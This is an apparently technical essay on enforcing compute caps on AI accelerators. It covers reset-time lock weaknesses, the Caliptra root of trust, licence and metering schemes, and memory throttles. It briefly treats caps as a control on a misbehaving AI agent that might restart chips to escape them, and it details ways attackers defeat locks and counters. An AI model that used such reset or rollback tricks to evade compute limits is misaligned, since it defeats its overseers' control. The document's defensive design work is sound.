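According to the Trusted Computing Group, it should be impossible to reset either the TPM or the processor that runs the first boot code without resetting the other. The TPM's measurement registers record a fingerprint of each program that starts during boot. If malware could reset the TPM alone, it could fill the empty registers with the fingerprints of harmless programs.

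For a compute cap, too, any event that unlocks the LIMIT register must also force trusted boot code to run before anything else can write to it. Raspberry Pi's RP2350 similarly resets its processors along with its one-time-programmable memory.

The TPM also has a permanent counter that goes up at each TPM Reset and another counter that goes up at each Restart or Resume. Its signed reports include both. Without them, a machine could report that it was running approved software, switch to something else, reset, and send another clean report undetected. The reset counter returns to zero when someone with the right password clears the TPM for a new owner. An accelerator that used such a counter to enforce a cap would have to prevent its owner from clearing it.

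### Locks that opened on waking

MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains a public catalogue of common design weaknesses. One entry, *CWE-1232*, covers locks that open, or protected registers that lose their values, when a device changes its power state.

One of MITRE's examples is a computer that locks the settings of its main memory at boot. When the computer wakes from hibernation, the firmware must reprogram those settings before it can copy the saved data back from disk. A lock that stayed closed would prevent this, so the wake-up process needs a way around it. Hostile code that ran during this partial reboot could change the settings before the lock closed again. MITRE recommends that trusted firmware store the settings securely and restore both the settings and the locks as they were.

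PC makers ran into a version of this problem with sleep mode, which the CERT Coordination Center described in 2015 in vulnerability note VU#976132. When a PC woke, its UEFI firmware (the code that starts the machine) replayed a stored script of hardware settings. Some manufacturers kept the script in memory that the operating system could change. An attacker who controlled the operating system could edit the script, put the PC to sleep and wake it again. The firmware then carried out the attacker's instructions before it had locked its own storage chip, which let the attacker replace the firmware. Fixing the flaw required firmware updates that protected the script.

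The TPM's exact definitions did not prevent a similar failure. In *A Bad Dream*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2018) demonstrated two attacks that exploited power management on ordinary hardware. In one of them, the computer went to sleep without first sending the TPM a command to save its state. When the computer woke, its firmware sent the TPM a command to restore a state that did not exist.

Under the standard, the TPM then returns an error, and the firmware is expected to start it again with the CLEAR option and take steps to stop malware from forging the measurement registers. Some firmware did not handle the error safely, which left the registers blank and let malware fill them with false fingerprints. *CVE-2018-6622 Detail*, from the US standards agency NIST, attributes the flaw to a "realistic interpretation of an obscure portion" of the standard, and lists every firmware maker that read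 it that way as affected. The fix spread slowly because, as Han and colleagues pointed out, it needed firmware patches specific to each type of hardware. Their other attack exploited a bug in tboot, a program that starts an operating system in a measured state, and did not depend on the standard.

For a compute cap, an interrupted or missing shutdown must be as safe as a normal one, because an adversary who controls the host decides whether the chip gets any warning before it loses power. Servers seldom sleep in normal use, but the new owner of a smuggled server can put it to sleep as often as they like.

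#### A lock with the wrong starting value

MITRE's other example comes from Hack@DAC'21, a contest in which participants look for security bugs in a chip design. The design had six registers that controlled access to registers elsewhere on the chip, including some in its encryption circuits. Access was restricted only when the controlling register held a 1. At reset, the design set all six to 0, which left access open until software restricted it. During that time, an attacker could read secret keys or change critical settings.

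The corrected design fills the registers with ones, so the locks start closed. Only the starting value changed. In the published code, the main reset, a second reset signal, and a signal that unlocked the chip's debug port all returned the registers to their starting value. In the faulty version, any of the three opened every lock, so a reviewer who tested only the main reset would have missed the other two signals.

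MITRE recommends testing locks across every supported power transition, both in simulation and on finished chips. Both are necessary because a simulation may not include the board's power supply or the firmware that handles waking.

### Caliptra's two levels of reset

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that chipmakers can build into a larger data-centre chip. The specification from CHIPS Alliance (2025), which hosts the project, lists GPUs and other accelerators among the intended devices. AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia contributed to it, and Google and Microsoft have committed to using Caliptra in their own cloud chips. Caliptra is therefore a better guide to future accelerators than the TPM, which is usually a separate device on the motherboard.

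A cold reset clears all of Caliptra's working state, after which Caliptra derives its secret keys again and loads its firmware. A warm reset restarts Caliptra's processor and most of its logic, but certain registers keep their values while the power stays on, and the SRAM is not cleared. Caliptra's boot ROM reads an internal register to tell which kind of reset occurred. After a warm reset, it skips the key derivation and firmware loading because the results of both are still there.

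This saves time, which matters for devices that have to recover from a reset quickly. But if an attacker has altered the loaded firmware, a warm reset might not remove the alteration.

At least one lock depends on the same distinction. After a reset, the surrounding chip copies fuse values into Caliptra's registers and then locks them. The lock survives a warm reset, and Caliptra ignores later writes to the registers. A compute cap could use a similar lock that only a loss of power would open. This would stop an AI agent that can restart the accelerator but cannot turn off the power, though not a person who can unplug the machine or an agent with access to the server's baseboard management controller.

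#### Opening and closing the debug port

Engineers use a debug port to inspect a chip and control its processors, so an open port can defeat many other protections. Caliptra allows the port on a finished chip to be opened without a cold boot, but it first clears its security-critical secrets and registers. Closing the port again always requires a cold boot.

CHIPS Alliance does not give a reason for the second rule, but one plausible reason is that someone could use the open port to plant code or data in memory that a warm reset would leave in place. If the port could then close without a cold boot, the chip would look secure while still containing the planted code or data.

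Clearing the secrets before opening the port would protect a weight key stored in Caliptra. To protect a compute cap, the chip would also have to set LIMIT to 0 before opening the port and keep it there until the next cold boot.

Caliptra cannot enforce all of this alone. Its hardware reads the chip's security state at every warm reset, but the specification makes the designer of the surrounding chip responsible for ensuring a cold boot where the rules require one. A chip with a perfect copy of Caliptra could therefore still fail to cold boot when it should.

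#### Resets that miss the root of trust

Most accelerators connect to their host over a PCIe bus, through which the host can send them a "hot reset". CHIPS Alliance warns that this reset may not reach Caliptra, which can be in a part of the chip that is powered and reset separately. If the lock on LIMIT were in the main part of such an accelerator, a hot reset would open the lock, but Caliptra would keep running and would not rerun the boot code that is supposed to close it.

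Caliptra can also restart while the rest of the chip keeps running. The specification suggests that chips support this, so that an operator can recover from an error in Caliptra without rebooting everything. If Caliptra held the usage counter in an ordinary register, the restart would wipe the counter while the arithmetic units went on working.

The effect of a reset also depends on its timing. A warm reset while Caliptra is starting up may leave it unusable until the next cold reset. If the reset comes while Caliptra is handling a request, it keeps working but may block the use of its production keys. Both outcomes protect the secrets but reduce availability, and an attacker could use them to disable a legitimate owner's chip.

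#### Changing firmware without a reset

Data-centre operators dislike restarts, so Caliptra also supports "hitless" updates, which replace firmware while the machine keeps running. A lock that lasts until reset stays in place during such an update, so the new firmware cannot raise the limit. It can correct a wrong limit only if the circuit accepts reductions.

A hitless update can also hide which firmware ran earlier. Suppose a chip updates from firmware version A to version B, which has a serious flaw, and then to C. A report of the current version would show only C, although an attacker might have used the flaw in B to plant something that is still there. Caliptra therefore keeps a cumulative fingerprint of every version since the last cold boot, which later firmware can add to but not erase.

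It also keeps a reboot counter for each component of the chip. In the specification's example, a component boots version A, restarts once, updates to B and then restarts twice more. The counter ends at 4, and the history is A, A, B, B, B. An outside checker can work out this history from the counter and a log of the two versions, even if nobody recorded the individual restarts. A similar record would help whoever issues compute licences notice a chip that restarts suspiciously often.

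### Resetting today's accelerators

Root can reset an NVIDIA GPU with nvidia-smi. According to the Linux kernel documentation, root can also reset many individual PCIe devices by writing to a file, and can choose the reset method if a device supports more than one.

AMD's Linux driver has its own set of reset methods, some of which restart more of the GPU than others. One of them, BACO ("bus active, chip off"), cuts power to most of the GPU but keeps the connection to the host on. A lock in the main part of the GPU would lose its state even though the server never turns off, so "loss of power" can be an unclear condition for opening a lock.

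Someone who rents Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) through its cloud gets a virtual machine, while Google keeps control of the power supply and the physical reset lines. A cap that relied on restricting resets would be easier to enforce there than on hardware in the user's own building.

GPU drivers commonly reset a device that has stopped responding, so an ordinary user may also be able to cause a reset by running a program that hangs the GPU. Even the user-level adversary could then exploit a lock or counter that a reset returns to a weaker state.

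On NVIDIA's GPUs, a reset also puts any new confidential computing setting into effect and lets the host deliver different firmware. Each reset would therefore give the host another chance to load older firmware that has no cap, if the chip still accepted it.

A reset has to finish erasing the unencrypted model weights in an H100's memory before it removes the access controls on that memory. Otherwise, the host could read any weights that were left. If the wipe is interrupted, it has to start again before anyone can use the memory. Caliptra follows the same order when it clears its secrets before opening the debug port.

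### The refill problem

A compute cap may limit a chip's total work as well as its speed. The simplest design counts down an allowance in an ordinary register and stops the chip at zero. But if every reset restores the register to its full value, a chip with an allowance of B operations can perform up to N × B operations over N resets, counting the first start as a reset.

Resets are also cheap. Suppose an allowance lasts for 100 hours at full speed and a reset takes two minutes. An owner who resets the chip whenever it stops will lose two minutes in every 6,002, or about 0.03% of the chip's time. More generally, if an allowance lasts for T minutes and a reset takes R minutes, the owner keeps this share of the chip's capacity:

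`share kept = T / (T + R)`

Making the allowance smaller does not help much. With ten-minute allowances and two-minute resets, the owner still keeps 83% of the chip's capacity. To hold the chip to 10%, each allowance would have to last only about 13 seconds, and legitimate users would then constantly need new licences.

#### Starting at zero

The chip could instead start with no allowance and do no work until it received a licence, as in James Petrie's licensing scheme for AI chips. A reset would then erase whatever was left of the allowance, so the owner would have no reason to cause one.

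The TPM can similarly limit how many times someone may use a key, and the creator of the limit can choose to keep the count in memory that a reboot clears. After a TPM Reset, the TPM treats the limit as never having been set and refuses all further uses of the key until an authorised party sets the limit again.

Starting at zero fails if the chip accepts the same licence twice. The owner could save a valid licence, use it up, reset the chip and load it again. Checking the signature does not prevent this, because the licence is genuine each time. The chip has to either keep a record of the licences it has used or accept only those made for the current start.

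#### Storing the count permanently

An owner would gain nothing by resetting a chip that remembered its total use. Fuses are the hardest memory to reverse, but they run out quickly. Caliptra's fuse counter for firmware versions has 128 bits. If an accelerator had the same number and each burnt fuse stood for 100 hours of use, the counter would last for 12,800 hours, or about 17 months of continuous work. The chip would also have to burn each fuse before the 100 hours began, because otherwise the owner could reset it after 99 hours and none of them would be counted.

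Rewritable memory can hold a much larger count, but frequent writing wears it out. The TPM solves this by keeping two copies of the counter. It updates the working copy, which is in ordinary memory, at every step. It updates the permanent copy only occasionally, for example once every 4,096 steps, and when it shuts down normally.

If the power fails without warning, the TPM restarts with the working copy of the counter set to the highest number it could have reached before the next scheduled save. In the Trusted Computing Group's example, the permanent copy holds 95,137 (in decimal), and the TPM sets the working copy to 98,303. The true figure may have been lower, but the counter never goes backwards.

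An accelerator that counted its use in seconds could do the same. The owner would lose up to 4,095 seconds of allowance, or about 68 minutes, each time the power failed suddenly. An honest user with occasional power cuts could tolerate that, but someone who reset the accelerator repeatedly would lose more allowance than they gained.

The TPM's clock does not follow this rule. It also saves its value only periodically, at gaps of up to about 70 minutes. After a sudden loss of power, it restarts from the last saved value, so it can repeat a period it has already counted. Its designers chose not to round the value up, because then each power cut would push the clock further into the future, and software cannot set it back.

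The standard describes how an attacker could use this to keep a time-limited key from ever expiring. He turns the machine on briefly, uses the key and cuts the power before the clock saves its value. A compute licence that relied on such a clock would have the same weakness. However, the TPM marks the clock's value as doubtful after an abrupt shutdown, and the standard suggests combining a time limit with a limit on restarts, for example 20 minutes or two reboots.

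Software must not be able to replace a counter with a new one either. The TPM lets users delete counters and create others, so it starts each new counter above the highest value any earlier one reached. If an accelerator kept the permanent copy of its count in a separate memory chip, the owner could also reset the count by copying the chip's contents while the allowance was full and writing them back later. The Trusted Computing Group allows TPMs to use external memory but advises that their security evaluation cover this kind of rollback.

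#### Asking for fresh permission

The chip could also generate a new random number after every reset and accept only a licence that contains it, so old licences would fail. The chip would not need to store its past use, so there would be no permanent count to tamper with.

This moves the problem to whoever issues the licences. If the issuer automatically granted a full allowance at every request, a chip reset N times would again get N allowances. The issuer therefore has to keep a record for each chip and grant only what remains. Unless the chip reported its use before an abrupt reset, the issuer cannot learn how much of the last allowance was used and would have to assume all of it was.

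| Remedy | What the chip must remember | Cost of a power cut to an honest owner | How an adversary could still get a refill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start at zero | Which licences it has used | The rest of the allowance | Load an old licence again, if the chip forgets it |
| Store the count permanently | Its total use | A small amount, from rounding up | Restore an earlier copy of the memory |
| Ask for fresh permission | Nothing about its past use | A delay, and perhaps the rest of the allowance | Persuade a careless issuer to grant the full amount again |

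A permanent count inside the accelerator's package looks like the best basis for chips that may be smuggled, because it works without a connection and an honest owner loses little in a power cut. The chip should still do no work until it has read the count. If it treated an unreadable count as zero use, an attacker could restore the allowance by damaging the memory.

### Thousands of chips, thousands of resets

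An accelerator in a large AI cluster can restart by itself, with the others in its server, or with the whole site after a power failure. A cap on the cluster's total work has to account for all three kinds of reset.

Volatile counters would fail just as badly on a large cluster as on one chip. Suppose 10,000 accelerators each had an allowance of 100 hours and needed two minutes to reset. If the owner reset them in turn, only about three would be unavailable at any moment. In a training run where all the chips have to work in step, the owner could save the model's progress and reset them all together, losing two minutes every 100 hours.

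Requiring fresh permission after each reset is manageable in normal operation but could delay recovery from an emergency. If each of the 10,000 chips restarted unexpectedly once every 100 days, the issuer would receive about 100 requests a day. After a power failure, it would receive 10,000 at once, and the cluster could not resume work until the issuer had answered them. A local server could hold a supply of licences for emergencies, but it would need the same protection against resets and rollback as the chips.

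The cluster could also share one allowance, which a central controller would give to the accelerators in small portions. Restarting an accelerator would then not gain any extra allowance if the chip came back with none. But the controller's own reset behaviour would become critical, because restoring an old copy of its records could refill the allowance for every chip at once.

If a new limit takes effect only at boot, accelerators that operators keep running for months will adopt it late. Until every chip has restarted, some will run under the new limit and others under the old one. A regulator who wanted a tighter cap by a certain date would need either a mandatory restart or a circuit that accepts lower limits while the chip runs.

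### A reset table for reviewers

A reviewer can test each event below and record whether the lock, the limit, the secrets in memory and the usage count are kept, cleared or restored, and which code restores them. An "unknown" should count as a failure until someone has tested the finished chip.

A design also fails if untrusted software can act while a lock is open, if the limit rises, if secrets are still in memory when their protection ends, or if the recorded use falls. The example accelerator with a volatile allowance would fail on its first row because a cold reset refills the allowance. The reset also leaves the lock open and LIMIT at 0, which is acceptable if trusted boot code runs next.

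| Event | Who may be able to cause it | What to check first | Lock | Limit | Secrets | Use count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold reset | Anyone who controls the power | Does the count survive a sudden power cut? | | | | |
| Warm reset | Host administrator | Which registers and memories keep their contents? | | | | |
| Reset of one core | Driver or firmware | Does the lock open while other cores are running? | | | | |
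| Reset of one device on the bus | Host administrator | Does the root of trust restart too? | | | | |
| Watchdog reset | Any program that can hang the chip | Does trusted boot code run afterwards? | | | | |
| Sleep and wake | Host administrator | What happens if nobody saved the state? | | | | |
| Hibernation and wake | Host administrator | Who restores the settings, and from where? | | | | |
| Power gating of one block | Driver or firmware | Is the lock or the counter inside the block? | | | | |
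| Brown-out | Anyone with access to the power supply | Can a short dip change some cells without a reset? | | | | |
| Re-initialisation by software | Driver or firmware | Does the command exclude the lock, limit and counter? | | | | |

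## Capping how much an accelerator computes

A compute cap can limit an accelerator's speed or its total work. An until-reset lock can enforce a speed cap directly, as in the LIMIT register example, without the chip having to count or record anything.

A cap on total work needs more components. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) names three: a licence that grants an amount of work, a meter that counts the work, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip once the allowance runs out. (Intel already sells licences, called Intel On Demand, that unlock functions on some of its chips.) The allowance falls constantly and rises with each new licence, so a simple lock bit cannot fix its value. The design also has to solve the problem of refilling the allowance.

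### Speed or total work

Policy proposals include limits on both total operations and operations per second. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) gives 10²⁵ operations as an example of a threshold for a training run and 10²⁰ operations per second as an example for a cluster. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how to verify AI treaties, also allows for either kind of limit.

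An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 10,000 of them running without interruption would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 11.6 days. If a lock held each chip to 40% of that speed, the same run would take 29 days, but an owner with 25,000 locked chips could still finish in 11.6. A speed cap therefore makes a large training run slower or more expensive without preventing it. To prevent the run, a cap on total work would have to limit each of the 10,000 chips to fewer than 10²¹ operations.

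A speed cap is more useful than a cap on total work against a misbehaving AI agent. Ma and Forzani argue that a throttled agent must either take longer, which gives people time to investigate, or switch to a weaker model. With only a cap on total work, the agent could run at full speed until it used up its allowance. The cap on total work is stronger for a smuggled accelerator because the chip eventually stops.

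A chip can have both caps, but they interact. If a throttle disables 60% of the chip's hardware without slowing its clock, a licence for a fixed number of clock cycles runs out as quickly as before but allows only 40% as much work.

### Choosing a unit

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposes a licensing scheme that measures usage in clock cycles. Every AI chip can count them, and the count closely tracks how long the chip has run. Many chips also have several clocks, so firmware could compare them to detect tampering. However, a clock ticks whether the chip is multiplying matrices or waiting for data, so two owners with the same allowance could get very different amounts of work from it.

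Arithmetic operations match the thresholds in regulations better, but someone has to define what counts as one. O'Gara and colleagues list floating-point and integer arithmetic separately, because developers use floating-point for accurate matrix multiplication and integers for fast multiplication. A meter on the floating-point units alone would not count the operations of a model that ran on 8-bit integers. If a meter treated all formats alike, an 8-bit multiplication would use up as much of the limit as a 32-bit one, although a chip can usually do several 8-bit multiplications in the time it takes to do one 32-bit multiplication.

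Energy has the advantage that an instrument outside the chip can measure it. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider energy use hard to falsify without physical changes. Converting joules into operations is difficult, however. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) measures the conversion rate on an A100, an older NVIDIA data-centre GPU. The experiment runs matrix multiplications whose operation count follows from their size (2n³ for two n-by-n matrices) and changes one factor at a time.

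The study distinguishes the average energy per operation from the extra energy that each additional operation takes. These differ because a chip also draws power when idle, so the average tends to fall as the chip gets busier. Another experiment adds hidden computation to a declared task and leaves the chip idle for the remaining time. A meter that converted joules to operations at a fixed rate would undercount operations in any number format, or at any voltage, that used less energy per operation than that rate.

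Traffic between chips can reveal distributed training, in which many accelerators work on one model. According to Ansari, the US Bureau of Industry and Security asked for comments on a proposal to limit communication with chips outside an authorised group to less than 1 gigabyte per second. An H100's NVLink connection, which links it to nearby GPUs, carries up to 900 gigabytes per second. Such a limit restricts how chips work together but doesn't cap how much each one can compute. It also becomes less effective as developers learn to train with less communication. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

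| Unit | What it follows well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles | How long the chip has run | Whether the chip was working or waiting |
| Arithmetic operations | The size of a computation | Formats outside the meter's definition; the purpose of the work |
| Memory traffic | Movement of weights and training data | Repeated work on data that stays in the chip's cache |
| Joules | How busy the hardware is | Differences in energy per operation |
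| Link traffic | Work that chips share | Work inside one chip; training that needs little communication |

Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer arithmetic as the main trigger because memory and link measurements are complex and vary between systems. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a chip could track several units at once, so that an attacker would have to falsify all of them consistently.

Developers can split work across many chips, and whatever unit is used, a meter on one accelerator cannot show whether its 10²⁰ operations were a small experiment or one part in 100,000 of a very large training run. Developers can also divide the work over time. Ansari lists four loopholes that Pistillo and Villalobos found in training thresholds: continuing to train an existing model, transferring abilities from a larger model, enlarging a partly trained model, and moving computation from training to use.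 All of these would count toward a cap on each chip's total work, but whoever set the allowances would need to know which chips were working together.

### A licence checked by firmware

Petrie designed the 2024 scheme for chips that already existed, so that a firmware update could deliver it. After the chip has verified its firmware at start-up, the scheme works as follows:

1. The firmware looks in permanent memory for an unused licence.
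2. It checks the signature, the chip's identity number and the amount granted. The licence's own number must be higher than that of any licence already used.
3. If no licence passes, the chip asks for one and refuses to compute.
4. If one passes, the firmware records its number and then adds the amount to the allowance.
5. The allowance falls with each clock cycle. At zero, the chip halts and the firmware returns to step 1.

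The order in step 4 prevents an owner from cutting the power between the two actions and using the licence again.

Petrie's example licence is for 10¹⁵ clock cycles. At 1.41 GHz, the A100's clock speed, it would last for:

`10^15 / (1.41 × 10^9) = about 709,000 seconds, or 8.2 days`

A chip in continuous use would need about 45 such licences a year. Petrie suggested recording them in unused fuses, of which a chip might have tens or hundreds. If each licence burnt one fuse, 100 fuses would last about two and a quarter years. Larger licences would use fewer fuses, but a stolen chip could then run longer before it stopped.

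The chip loses any remaining allowance when it powers off. An accelerator that failed one day into the example licence would lose about 7.2 days. A chip that restarted unexpectedly once every 100 days would lose half a licence each time on average, or about 4% of its paid-for use. Keeping the remainder would require memory that the chip could rewrite but its owner could not.

The scheme needs firmware verification, rollback protection and permanent memory that an attacker cannot easily change. Petrie inferred from NVIDIA's product documents that the H100 had all three, but could not determine how much of the memory was free. He estimated that developers could build a proof of concept in about three months and a sturdier version in six. He thought the changes were probably simpler than the limiter NVIDIA introduced in 2021 to slow cryptocurrency mining. No chipmaker has publicly documented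 such an update.

An until-reset lock could protect the parts that should not change while the chip runs, including the on/off switches for the meter and the throttle, the meter's choice of clock, and the public key the firmware uses to check signatures. Boot code would set these and lock them before starting the more complicated firmware. An attacker who later exploited a bug in that firmware would then be unable to turn off the meter.

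The attacker could still write a huge number into the allowance. To prevent this, the hardware would have to accept decreases from any firmware but increases only from a separate circuit that had verified a licence. A firmware update cannot add such a circuit, or even a lock bit, to a chip that lacks one. The scheme's main advantage is that it could work on existing chips, but this also means its allowance remains only as secure as the firmware.

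### Thousands of security blocks

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, replaced the single firmware check with thousands of small circuits spread across the chip. Each security block performs a simple but essential task, such as adding numbers or directing data left or right. It also has its own allowance, which follows four rules:

- The allowance is zero when the chip powers on.
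- It rises by a specified amount when the block receives a valid licence.
- It falls by one for each operation that the block authorises.
- At zero, the block stops performing its task.

To obtain a licence, the block generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The chip sends the nonce to the authoriser, usually through the owner's computer. The authoriser signs a licence for that nonce with a private key, and the block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring. The owner's computer and the circuits that carry the messages don't have to be trustworthy, because they can stop a licence from arriving but cannot forge one.

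An old licence would work again only if a nonce repeated. Petrie estimates that a new nonce with 128 random bits has about a 10⁻²⁵ chance of matching any earlier licence, even after five years of twice-daily licences for a million chips. This estimate assumes that the random number generator works properly.

Most of a block's circuitry checks signatures, which takes about 9,000 logic gates in a compact design. At four transistors per gate, the whole block has fewer than 40,000 transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the chip. Fitting the blocks in without slowing the surrounding circuits may be a bigger problem than their area, and Petrie acknowledges that they could complicate the chip's physical layout.

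Chips may also have to send more data than Petrie estimates. The estimate of about 10 kilobytes of nonces per chip is enough for only about 600 blocks. With 10,000 blocks, the nonces alone would take 160 kilobytes per chip, and a cluster of 10,000 chips would send 1.6 gigabytes for each round of licences. A data centre could easily transmit this, but a facility without an internet connection would have to inspect or physically carry it.

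Separate allowances also make the total harder to set. A heavily used adder might use up its allowance while a rarely used routing switch still had most of its own. Because one stopped block makes the computation faulty, the busiest block would effectively set the limit for the whole chip. To grant a week of use, an authoriser would need to know how evenly ordinary programs spread their work across the blocks, or give every block enough for the worst case.

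Petrie suggests mixing several types of block in case one has an unexpected weakness. One type uses no cryptography and shares 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser. Each licence must include 50 of these bits, which the block selects at random. After 100 monthly licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half of the secret and would still have to guess about 25 of the 50 bits, which would take about a year with a one-second delay per guess. But every power-off erases the allowance and requires another licence, so frequent restarts would reveal the secret faster. This type would be a poor choice for a chip whose owner could restart it at will and still receive licences.

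The blocks are locks that start closed and open only for a valid licence, so a lock that holds until reset would add little to the allowance itself. But a block can only allow or stop its task, so the until-reset lock could still add a speed limit. For example, boot code could lock LIMIT at 40 while the blocks controlled how long the chip ran. The chip has many blocks mainly to defend against tampering, because an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the logic they control.

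### A guarantee processor on the data path

FlexHEG, short for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", puts the checks in one small computer, the guarantee processor, which is sealed in an enclosure with the accelerator. The guarantee processor monitors the accelerator and applies a set of rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) includes limits on total training compute among the possible rules. Authorised parties could change the rules after the chip is sold, and the guarantee processor could block a chip that failed to install updates.

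For stronger enforcement, Petrie and Aarne give the guarantee processor an interlock, a component that all data and instructions must pass through to enter or leave the accelerator. *flex HEGs memo* (2024) describes an early version, in which a program's instructions must go through a "compliance processor" before the accelerator can load them. To enforce a cap, the guarantee processor would close the interlock. The accelerator might finish the work it had already loaded but would receive no more.

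The interlock can treat the accelerator as a black box, which makes the design easier to adapt to chips from different manufacturers. But the data going in and out does not directly show how much arithmetic happened inside. Petrie and Aarne suggest taking the count from the accelerator's own performance counters, from the programs it runs, or from its power use. The first two methods require some trust in the accelerator. The guarantee processor could check the accelerator by repeating a random sample of its calculations and comparing the answers.

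The interlock's location determines what it can monitor and how fast it must work. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes per second with its main memory, 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink and 128 gigabytes per second over PCIe. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting this traffic would take about 11% of the chip's computing power for main memory, 3% for NVLink and 0.5% for PCIe, unless dedicated circuits did the encryption.

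Some consider the network interface controller, the card that connects a server to the rest of the cluster, a promising place for an interlock because it is replaceable. But GPUs that communicate directly over NVLink bypass this card, so an interlock there could miss work shared within one server. A small cluster might also do a lot of computation while sending little data through the card.

An until-reset lock would help keep the interlock in the path. At boot, the guarantee processor could disable the accelerator's other connections and lock those settings before the host began sending work. Without the lock, a driver might be able to turn on an unused connection and bypass the interlock. Locking the rules as well would protect them if an attacker later took over the guarantee processor's firmware, but any new rule would have to wait for a restart.

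#### Counting across a cluster

Petrie and Aarne also describe how interlocks could count the operations used to train a model across many chips. Simply adding up each chip's total would count some work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If B reports a total of 3,000 and A adds this to its own 2,000, A will record 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000.

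Each interlock therefore keeps a log with a separate count for every chip whose work could have influenced its data, and attaches this log to everything it sends. An interlock that receives data adds any new chips to its own log and, for chips already there, keeps the higher of the two counts. In the example, A ends up with a count of 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B.

For a million chips, the log would take up about 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this small beside the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange. But sending the log over a network link of 100 gigabytes per second would take about 0.3 milliseconds, which could be a burden for chips that exchange many short messages. Petrie and Aarne suggest that some chips could summarise the counts of a whole group.

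The scheme handles resets differently from a meter on one chip. Each accelerator begins with a cold reset that deletes its data, and its interlock then starts a new count at zero. The reset does not renew the owner's computing allowance, provided that saved work keeps its log, because loading a half-trained model after a reset also restores the model's earlier count.

An owner could try to remove the log and present the model as ordinary training data. As a safeguard, large amounts of outside data would need either an auditor's approval or proof that the data had existed for a certain time. Petrie and Aarne use a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a delay of three months as an example. Reaching 10²⁷ operations would then take ten consecutive runs with nine waits between them, or at least 27 months. (Petrie and Aarne give 30 months, which counts ten waits.) The delay would make hiding the larger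 run very slow, though it would not prevent it.

### Reusing performance counters

Modern accelerators contain performance counters, which programmers use to find out why a program is slow. Ansari reports that the H100's counters cover arithmetic, instructions, memory accesses, link traffic and power. A chipmaker could add logic that compares a counter's reading with a maximum set by a licence. This is the cheapest metering design because much of the circuitry already exists. Ansari also considers it the weakest against an adversary, because the counters were designed for debugging and are accessible through firmware interfaces.

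The counters may also be too small. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, a 64-bit counter that counted every operation would wrap around to zero after about 5.1 hours. A 64-bit counter of clock cycles would last more than 400 years. Petrie and Aarne allow 96 bits for each chip's operation count, which avoids the problem. A chipmaker could also count in larger units, such as millions of operations.

An until-reset lock would add more here than in the other designs. A performance counter usually has controls that select what it counts and that start, stop and clear it. Software could defeat a cap through any of these, so boot code would have to lock all of them, as well as direct writes to the count. Programmers could then no longer use that counter for its original purpose, so the chip should have a separate one for the cap.

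The counter also needs a direct connection to the throttle. If firmware had to read the counter and decide whether to slow the chip, the firmware-level adversary could skip that step even with the counter locked. Adding a separate counter, locks and a direct connection would require a new chip, which removes much of the advantage of reusing old circuits. Ansari suggests using existing counters in the near term, for domestic rules with cooperative data-centre operators.

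### Throttling through the memory system

A throttle can restrict the memory that supplies data to the arithmetic units instead of turning those units off. In the July 2026 Princeton University study, Ma and Forzani tested ways to slow a language model by doing this. They ran the tests on a simulated A100 in Accel-Sim, which simulates a GPU cycle by cycle.

The simulation modeled separately the two phases in which a language model answers a prompt. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, using large matrix multiplications. In decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip spends more of its time fetching data. For each throttle, the simulation reduced the available resource in steps to one-eighth, or increased a delay to eight times normal.

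Ma and Forzani selected four mechanisms. Three of them restrict the L2 cache, a fast memory that all of the GPU's cores share, and one restricts the smaller "shared memory" inside each core. Their cost estimates count flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit:

| Mechanism | How it works | Performance lost in prefill | Performance lost in decode | Extra flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | Stops new data from entering part of the cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
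| Slower L2 cache | Holds each request for extra cycles | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| Fewer L2 replies | Sends at most one reply in a set number of cycles | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Fewer shared-memory ports | Lets fewer requests through in each cycle | 63% | 17% | None |

At an 80% loss of performance, the same work takes five times as long. The results also show that no single one of these mechanisms can cap both phases. Shrinking the L2 cache severely slows prefill, because its matrix multiplications reuse data from the cache. Decode reuses little, so it loses only 3%. Slowing the cache slows decode much more than prefill, because prefill has enough other work to do while it waits.

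The boundary between the phases also depends on how many tokens the operator has the chip process together. In Ma and Forzani's tests, the decode throttle worked best on small batches and the prefill throttles on large ones, with the crossover between about 512 and 1,024 tokens. An adversary who knew which throttle was active could choose a batch size that the throttle affected less, so a cap would need at least two throttles.

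Most pairs of throttles reduced performance less than multiplying their separate effects would suggest, because once one part of the memory system holds up the work, a second restriction matters less. A few pairs reduced it more. In prefill, a smaller L2 cache sends more requests to the GPU's main memory, so also slowing the main memory reduces performance more than expected from the separate results.

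Ma and Forzani chose the four mechanisms partly to limit the effect on other programs. The L2 throttles slowed six non-AI programs, including scientific and graphics workloads, far less than they slowed the language model. The same was true of the shared-memory throttle, with one exception, but disabling whole cores slowed nearly every program.

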